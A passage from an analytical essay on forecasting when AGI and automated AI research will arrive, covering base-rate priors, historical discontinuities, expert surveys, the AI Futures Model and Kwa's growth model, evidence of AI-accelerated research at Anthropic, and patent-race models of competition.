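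The unit of trial makes a bigger difference. Suppose that the forecaster in the gamma example counts research effort instead of years, and that the next five years will bring three times as much effort as the last five. The chance of success is then 1 − 15/30, or 50%, twice what it was when counting years. Davidson defines trials as percentage increases in the total of researcher-years so far, or in the compute used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so the years up to 2036 contain a great many trials. His results for AGI by 2036 are:

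| Unit of trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson weighted the different versions by intuition, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

A forecaster who chooses the unit of trial for a prior also makes an assumption about how much effort affects the date of a breakthrough. A prior that counts calendar years gives the same date whether or not developers race, while one that counts compute or researchers gives an earlier date if they race.

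A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from Epoch AI, objects that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson, whose method it explains, answers that the trials are only a device for producing a spread of dates. When he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps instead, the two models' yearly probabilities were within a factor of two of each other after a few decades. A more serious weakness, which he also acknowledges, is that the method ignores how close current systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high. By 2026, the ignored evidence includes several years of fast growth in measured capability, so those probabilities may well be too low.

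### How often technologies jump

Other technologies offer some evidence on whether progress tends to come in leaps. The research group AI Impacts looked for leaps in 38 historical trends, from bridge spans to explosives, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each leap by how many years earlier it came than the past trend predicted. For example, if a trend gains two units a year and an invention then adds 200 units in five years, the invention has delivered 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early.

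AI Impacts found ten events that put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace and stood clearly apart from the earlier pattern. Such jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, which gives a trend about a 0.5% chance of one in five years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends where it suspected jumps. It found no jump of even ten years in the two AI cases it studied, chess programs and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system often treated as the start of the deep learning boom.

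AI Impacts' finding offers limited reassurance because it counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A two-year jump would multiply horizons by 64 and make most current forecasts wrong, but AI Impacts would not have counted it.

The causes of past jumps may be more useful for dating a breakthrough than their frequency. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes several jumps that came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew the whole way and the record quadrupled. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted it. Steady gains in an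 AI's reliability might likewise make little difference to a company until the AI can finish a job without supervision. Nuclear weapons were different, because they relied on a newly discovered source of energy and had few precursors in the trend for explosives.

Some breakthroughs mattered mainly because growth was faster afterwards. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the discoveries of the late 1980s it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. A forecaster who correctly dates such a breakthrough but assumes the old growth rate will continue will be badly wrong within a few years.

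### A few large innovations or many small ones

If AI advances through many small improvements, their timing averages out and a trend line is a good guide. If it depends on a few large ones, the next may come earlier or later than the trend suggests. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributed about 20% of the gains from better algorithms over nine years to the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's language models. It found no clear slowdown after the transformer's introduction. The 20% is measured on a logarithmic scale, where a sevenfold gain is a fifth of the way to a 20,000-fold gain.

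Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that progress was far more concentrated. They removed individual innovations from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the innovations and the switch to the transformer together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

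Next, they compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the advantage is 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the small innovations multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

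The extrapolation is long because none of the transformers had more than 29 million parameters, so a small error in how fast the advantage grows would change the figure of 352 considerably. The total also falls short of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work estimated for the same years. Better data or a long tail of small innovations may explain some of the difference, which would make progress less concentrated than the 88% figure suggests.

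If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, a breakthrough can have a clear date without causing a jump in the trend. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but most of its benefit arrived gradually as developers trained larger models. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that AI advances through many small steps. Their findings also imply that progress in algorithms would slow if developers stopped increasing their compute, and that small experiments may not reveal an important new method.

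The gamma prior can turn this history into a rough forecast. The prior again has a shape of 1 and a rate of 10 years. Counting the transformer and Chinchilla scaling as two successes in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 raises the shape to 3 and the rate to 21 years. The chance of another such innovation in the following five years is then 1 − (21/26)^3, or 47%. It falls to 35% if Chinchilla scaling is too small to count. Both figures depend on choosing the successes in hindsight, and neither gives a date for AGI, because nobody knows how many such innovations AGI needs.

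### Did reasoning models break the trend?

In late 2024, OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and Berg's estimate that the improvement was equivalent to using ten times as much compute for the initial training. The models also cost much more to run. The 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 works out at 2.83-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 2.2 years of progress in algorithms. Compute for notable models also grew about 4.1-fold a year. At the combined rate of growth in algorithms and compute, reasoning models were worth about 11 months of progress.

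The capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a second check with AI Impacts' method. The frontier rose by 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At the slow pace of the preceding 15 months, that gain would have taken five years, so GPT-5 was nearly four years early by that measure. At the average pace of 0.55 units a year, it was only about four months early, but that average includes the fast period. Reasoning was also not the only change between the two models.

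Reasoning models therefore look more like a change in slope than a jump, and they were not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Whether they "broke the trend" depends mostly on which years the trend is fitted to.

### What experts expect

Expert forecasts can draw on evidence that none of these models use, such as how current systems fail and what researchers plan to try next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than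 five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions.

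AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, it published the latest results in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. The median forecast for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found participants through conferences and journals where those companies now publish less.

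The smallest of the recent surveys also produced the most bullish forecasts. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. It also reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The first three groups total 66%, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought that AGI needed a breakthrough and also that it already existed or would arrive within five years.

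| Who answered | When | Milestone | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
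| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Researchers surveyed by Cybernews | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |

The dates do not match the difficulty of the milestones. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to automate every occupation, but AI Impacts' respondents put the second milestone 56 years after the first. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. The institute's panel considered only non-physical work and answered more than a year later, yet gave a date after 2042. A forecaster who takes any of these years at face value is relying heavily on the wording of a question.

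Forecasting platforms reward accuracy over time and let people update their forecasts whenever they like. Around the end of 2025, an aggregate of questions on two of these platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, implied a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The wording problem also affects this aggregate, because its questions may describe different systems.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

AGI forecasts are hard to grade because, according to most experts, AGI has not arrived. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Domain experts gave it an 8.6% chance.

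The institute's 2026 panel had a similar experience much sooner. In late April, the best 80% time horizon on METR's tests was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's trend since 2019 but is much slower than its trend since 2023.

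Forecasters have also overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts AI rapidly improving itself in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was 2028. The gap can be much larger, as in the gamma example, where the most likely year for success is the first and the median is ten years away. A scenario set in the most likely year will therefore often look too early even if the forecast behind it is not wrong.

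By January 2026, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. He said events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier. The intelligence explosion looks likely in 2027 "after all", according to the title of the November update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Within 19 months, the forecast moved years later and then returned to where it began. The scenario may still prove right about the year, but no single version of that date deserved much trust.

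### How much each source should count

The value of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by a ratio of 3.7. It would favour someone who had said 50% over the superforecasters by a ratio of 22. But the tournament had 172 questions, and people remember this one because the result was surprising. A fair comparison multiplies the ratios for all the resolved questions, including those where the cautious forecast was right.

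Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they share their information. In the gamma example, the chance of a breakthrough within five years is 25%, or odds of 1:3. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to predict a breakthrough if one is coming than if one isn't. One such prediction changes the odds to 2:3, or 40%. Ten independent predictions would change them to 1,024:3, or more than 99%. If all ten experts formed their view from the same METR chart, however, the probability is still 40%.

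On real panels, experts' errors are usually partly shared. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred forecasts is only about as good as averaging two independent ones. Shared errors are likely in AI forecasting because many forecasters use the same sources. The AI Futures Project built its original model around METR's time horizons, the institute's panel answers questions about the same measure, and people on forecasting platforms can read both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging can cancel out some of the disagreement, but it cannot add information that no one on the panel has.

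The institute's AGI question adds a complication because its answer depends on what the panel will believe in the future. The panel might not recognize AGI until years after it arrives, or might never do so if the panelists read the definition differently. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has had to revise one report because of an error involving this kind of question.

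### Too slow, or misled by benchmarks?

Current forecasts, as well as a couple of missed predictions, suggest that forecasters underestimate the pace of progress. The median expert on the institute's panel expects an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. Mythos Preview's horizon is already 3 hours 6 minutes, so even if horizons doubled only every seven months, they would reach eight hours in early 2027. The panel may have allowed for a slowdown or for the difficulty of measuring such long horizons, but the allowance would have to be large to explain the gap.

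Forecasts have also tended to move in one direction. The AI Impacts median came 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, although in the gamma example eight years without success would have pushed it further away. Experts on the institute's panel who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Good Bayesian forecasters change their minds often, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the change, because if they expect to move to earlier dates next year, they should do so now.

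Benchmark progress, however, may be a poor guide to when AI will reach broad milestones. The institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where AI improves most slowly, and a benchmark average can rise quickly without any progress there. The choice of baseline can also exaggerate progress. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those transformers.

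Both arguments can be right, because the evidence that forecasters are too slow comes mainly from mathematics and software, where a program or a marking scheme can check the answer, while the objection to benchmarks is strongest for work that is hard to score. Dates for automated coding should therefore follow the measured trends fairly closely. Those trends also justify moving the date for AGI in the institute's sense earlier, but by much less. To set that date, a forecaster also needs a separate estimate of how quickly AI is improving at the work that benchmarks leave out.

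## How do growth models turn compute and AI-assisted research into a forecast?

Growth models calculate how changes in the inputs to research, mainly compute and researchers' labour, affect how fast AI improves. They can therefore include the effect of AI doing much of the research that produces its successors. Trend lines extend past growth without explaining it, and AI did little of the research behind that growth.

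### Harder ideas and better tools

These models usually represent progress as software efficiency, written S. If S doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by S, so a developer that triples its compute and doubles its efficiency increases its effective compute sixfold. The models use effective compute to track capability.

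The standard growth law, known as the Jones model, is

growth rate of S = R / S^β

where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth that a given effort produces by 29%. To keep S doubling on schedule, a developer has to raise its effort by 41% per doubling. A steady exponential trend can therefore hide rapidly growing effort, and it would flatten if the effort stopped growing.

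AI assistance adds a feedback loop because better AI raises research effort, R. Suppose each doubling of S raises R by m doublings. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(m − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the one before. Without extra people or chips, progress speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if m is smaller. The table gives the length of each doubling in months when β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

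| Doubling of S | No feedback (m = 0) | Weak feedback (m = 0.25) | Strong feedback (m = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 14.3 | 10.1 |
| Third | 24 | 17 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 34 | 20.2 | 7.1 |
| Fifth | 48 | 24 | 6 |
| All five | 135 | 87 | 44 |

With strong feedback, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. Real growth has a limit, so the formula can only hold well below it.

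Even weak feedback reduces how fast inputs must grow to sustain the pace of progress. To hold the doubling time at 12 months, extra compute and staff would have to raise effort by 41% a year without feedback, but by only 19% with weak feedback. AI progress can therefore accelerate for a while even if m is below β, as long as compute grows fast enough.

### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies this law to the leading AI company in three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's entire coding staff. The forecaster extends METR's time-horizon trend and guesses how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The project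 favours assuming that doublings get easier because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length. That would require an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches.

In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Adding coders, human or AI, brings diminishing returns, so a hundred times as much parallel coding labour speeds up coding only about tenfold. Coding labour and compute together then determine how many experiments the company can run.

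The second stage is about research judgement, which the project calls research taste. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* explains that AI researchers have plenty of ideas but can't tell in advance which will work, so they train a model with each change and see whether it improves. Taste matters because each experiment uses scarce compute, and some people are much better than others at choosing useful ones. In the median case of the project's model, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the taste of the company's best researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary.

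In the third stage, AI improves itself. Some simulations go from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the feedback weakens and further progress depends on more compute. Faster coding adds little by this point because the company lacks the compute to run more experiments. Better research taste still helps because each experiment yields more.

The project therefore asks whether improving taste could sustain an acceleration on its own, with no additional coding or compute. It calls this a taste-only singularity. The condition is again that m exceeds β, with m now counting the doublings of research taste per doubling of effective compute. The median values are about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β, so taste doubles only once for every four doublings of effective compute. Each doubling of research speed then takes

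2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the one before. In the median case, taste alone does not produce runaway growth, but in 38% of simulations it does. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the last.

Small revisions can move the median case close to the threshold. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves by about a tenth and his ratio of top to median researchers from 3.7 to 4. If β stayed the same, these changes would raise m to about 0.29, and each doubling would take 7% longer than the last instead of 20% longer.

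### From uncertain parameters to a date

The full model has 33 parameters. According to the project, only some of their values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses, so each parameter gets a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the equations forward and records when each milestone arrives. It repeats this many times, and the median forecast for a milestone is the date by which half of the runs have reached it.

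The AI Futures Project published a simpler model with three parameters in August 2026. It forecasts coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, by assuming that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

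Kokotajlo was unsure of all three numbers. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the full model's median for the required uplift was 32. For balance, the table also includes a slower doubling time and a lower required uplift. It shows the months until the Automated Coder.

| Doubling time | Required uplift 10 | Required uplift 20 | Required uplift 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
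| 3.6 months | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| 5 months | 16 | 21 | 25 |
| 7 months | 22 | 30 | 35 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median is 21 months and the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 is one in three. The real model draws from continuous distributions and links some of the parameters, but it works the same way. The spread of dates reflects only the uncertainty the forecaster included. It doesn't account for the possibility that uplift does not grow exponentially, which would make all nine dates wrong.

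### How the forecasts moved in 2026

With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. By April, Lifland's median had moved to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's to mid-2028.

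In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, because METR's new test suite and newly tested models pointed to faster growth. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

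In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added coding uplift and AI company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each forecaster chose the parameters for all three, and the project admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The update also accounted for the time it takes to retrain a model with new methods, which lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs.

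The largest revision came in November, after METR concluded that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

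They then discarded all simulations that did not match the new figure. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of AI that surpasses top experts in every field before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

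Discarding simulations in this way applies Bayes' rule, but it assumes that the model is sound. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% sure of that and had given a 10% chance that the model lacked some important source of acceleration. If the new figure had a probability of 4% under a sound model and 30% under an incomplete one, the chance that something is missing rises to 45%. The few surviving simulations would then be a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

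### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa built a smaller model on the same foundations, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026. Its growth law is

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

where L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so when f is 0.9, each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour as before. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute and approaches 100% without reaching it.

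The midpoints of Kwa's parameter ranges give a rough forecast by hand. In January 2026, f is 37.5%. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes 17 times as much effective compute, and raising it from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold a year just after that, while software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. If software kept up that pace, effective compute would grow 13-fold a year for three years and then tenfold a year for three more. It would grow 2.2-million-fold in total, so 99% automation would arrive around the start of 2032. In Kwa's simulations, where software growth changes over time, the median is somewhat later. The note gives it as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another.

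AI-assisted research contributes little to this result. At the midpoints, α is 0.21, so automating 99% of tasks speeds up research only 2.6-fold, even though the remaining tasks get 100 times as much labour. Growth in compute has a larger effect on research output.

The two models' dates are hard to compare directly because they refer to different milestones. An Automated Coder does all the coding, while Kwa's 99% covers all AI research. Kwa also makes several assumptions that delay automation. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite level of capability. With Kwa's starting point and slope, a curve of that shape would reach full automation with about one-eightieth of the effective compute his own curve needs to reach 99%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the difference is nearly two years.

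Kwa also leaves out easier horizon doublings and superhuman research taste, the two main sources of sudden acceleration in the larger model. But he assumes that additional compute can raise research output without limit, which favours faster progress. The AI Futures Model caps that increase if labour stays the same.

The additional parameters let the larger model separate coding from taste and follow events after the Automated Coder, which Kwa's model was not built to do. They also make the larger model harder to understand and more sensitive to guesses. Kwa found that changing one of its parameters, for how quickly horizon doublings get easier, could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The dates from Kwa's model depend mostly on β and on how fast automation rises with effective compute. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of his range, the median is 2034.

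The smaller model seems the better starting point for estimating when AI will do most AI research, because it is easier to see which guess produces the date. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or developers deliberately slow down. That confidence seems premature because both models rest on a guessed link between effective compute and the automation of real research. Kwa himself doubts that anyone can test his model on past data, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

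### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Developers' measures suggest that AI's role in research is growing quickly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its Claude models led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The rising success rates of OpenAI's coding agents also suggest that AI's role in research is growing.

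Neither figure is a direct substitute for f. Kwa put f at 25% to 50% in January 2026, while Anthropic's figure was still below 1% a month later. An AI can take over many small tasks long before it leads a project. The two measures also rise at very different speeds. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 1% to 26% in six months is about eight times as fast as the rise in f at the midpoints of Kwa's ranges. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's automation levels and got a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. That date depends on the assumption that leading the last quarter of the work is no harder for AI than leading the first.

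Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the company's overall progress would suggest. People using its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Kwa's formula can reconcile the two. In it, 12 times the labour makes software progress 1.7 times as fast if α is 0.21, and 2.4 times as fast if α is 0.35, the top of his range. METR found no acceleration in the growth of training compute, so overall progress would speed up less, to between about 1.4 and 1.9 times its old pace, a range that includes the 1.7-fold speed-up Lifland and colleagues derived.

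This works only if the staff estimate their productivity accurately, and such estimates tend to be too high. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their coding uplift at 4x on average, while a METR study had measured between 1.04x and 1.2x. The AI Futures Project notes that METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

METR's estimate of the acceleration also depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative choices, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. If 1.4 is right and AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only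 about 1.3. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts would then need much less revision.

Outsiders could easily have missed the change. As Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, released models alone are compatible with steady progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

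Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its internal numbers. In August, it said in the public version of a document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

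Together, this is good evidence that the feedback exists. It does not show whether m exceeds β, because compute was growing throughout, which can speed up a developer even when the feedback is weak.

### When experiments run out of compute

The main argument against runaway growth is that AI can multiply researchers but not chips. If every idea has to be tested in an experiment that uses compute, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for compute.

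How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which multiplying labour always multiplies output by a smaller factor. The AI Futures Model uses a formula with an adjustable substitution parameter, whose median value is about −0.15. A value of zero would give Cobb-Douglas, and lower values mean that compute limits output more. The table shows research output at fixed compute for both formulas, with a labour weight of 0.235, the midpoint of Kwa's range for labour's share.

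| Labour grows | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, substitution at −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 100-fold | 3-fold | 2.3-fold |
| A million-fold | 26-fold | 4.6-fold |
| Without limit | No limit | 6-fold |

At the 12-fold productivity reported by Anthropic's staff, the two formulas give almost the same result, so evidence from 2026 can't settle how much AI labour will achieve later. The AI Futures Model's estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 2-fold to about 200-fold for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour.

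METR expects no bottleneck to halt progress at Anthropic soon, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis. The AI Futures Project offers two reasons to think a shortage of compute will not stop progress. Better research taste gets more from each experiment, and a company with abundant AI labour can turn to research that needs fewer chips. Both reasons are plausible, but compute would still matter. A forecast of very fast progress requires at least one of these effects to work on a scale that nobody has yet observed.

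### One developer, at full speed

The AI Futures Model follows the leading company, and the forecaster sets the growth of its compute and staff in advance. Kwa does the same and assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029. Neither model includes a rival whose actions could change how hard the developer tries to advance its AI. Epoch AI's GATE model adds investment, which pays for the compute that drives automation.

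Competition therefore enters the first two models only through their inputs. The compute growth they assume fits an industry that keeps spending heavily. Since August, the AI Futures Project has said that its forecasts assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Its date for a milestone is therefore an estimate of how soon developers could reach it, and the likely date is later if there is a real chance that they will slow down.

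The growth law can be used to estimate roughly how much a slowdown would achieve. When m is below β, the growth rate of software efficiency eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of effort from added compute and staff, so halving effort growth halves the long-run pace of software progress. When m is above β, progress accelerates even if inputs stay constant. Halving effort would make each doubling of efficiency take twice as long, but each doubling would still be faster than the last. Neither model explains why a developer chooses a given level of effort, whereas Gan treats the research share as a choice that depends on what rivals do.

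## Does having rivals make developers go faster?

Economists studied this question with models of patent races long before there were AI companies. In these models, several firms compete to make an invention, and the first to make it gets the whole reward. In most of them, adding a rival makes the invention arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on how close the race is and on what the loser gets. Under some assumptions, adding a rival makes each firm work less.

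### Two developers and one breakthrough

Suppose two developers are racing for a breakthrough that is worth 100 to whichever makes it first and nothing to anyone else. Each chooses its own yearly hazard rate x and pays 100x² a year until one of them succeeds, so doubling the hazard rate quadruples the yearly cost. Both discount the future by 10% a year. The set-up follows *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980).

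A developer with no rival does best with a hazard of 0.23 a year, so the expected wait is 4.3 years. Against an identical rival, the Nash equilibrium hazard is 0.36 for each developer. Because their attempts are independent, the hazards add up to 0.72, and the expected wait falls to 1.4 years. If both had stayed at 0.23, the wait would have been 2.2 years. About three quarters of the time saved therefore comes from having a second attempt, and the rest from both developers working harder.

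Developers work harder when they have a rival because the rival may win while they wait. A developer that succeeds now gains the prize, worth 100, but gives up the chance of winning it later. Without a rival, that chance is worth 54, so succeeding now adds 46. A rival lowers the value of the chance to 28, which raises the gain from succeeding now to 72. Each developer raises its hazard, x, until the marginal cost, 200x, equals this gain, so the hazard is 0.23 without a rival and 0.36 with one.

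The result changes if developers pay the whole cost at the start, as firms do in Loury's older model in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). The table compares the two models. Both use the same cost formula, but in Loury's the cost is a single payment.

| Developers | Hazard of each, yearly costs | Expected wait | Hazard of each, one payment | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 52 months | 0.30 | 39 months |
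| 2 | 0.36 | 17 months | 0.35 | 17 months |
| 3 | 0.41 | 10 months | 0.32 | 12 months |
| 4 | 0.43 | 7 months | 0.30 | 10 months |

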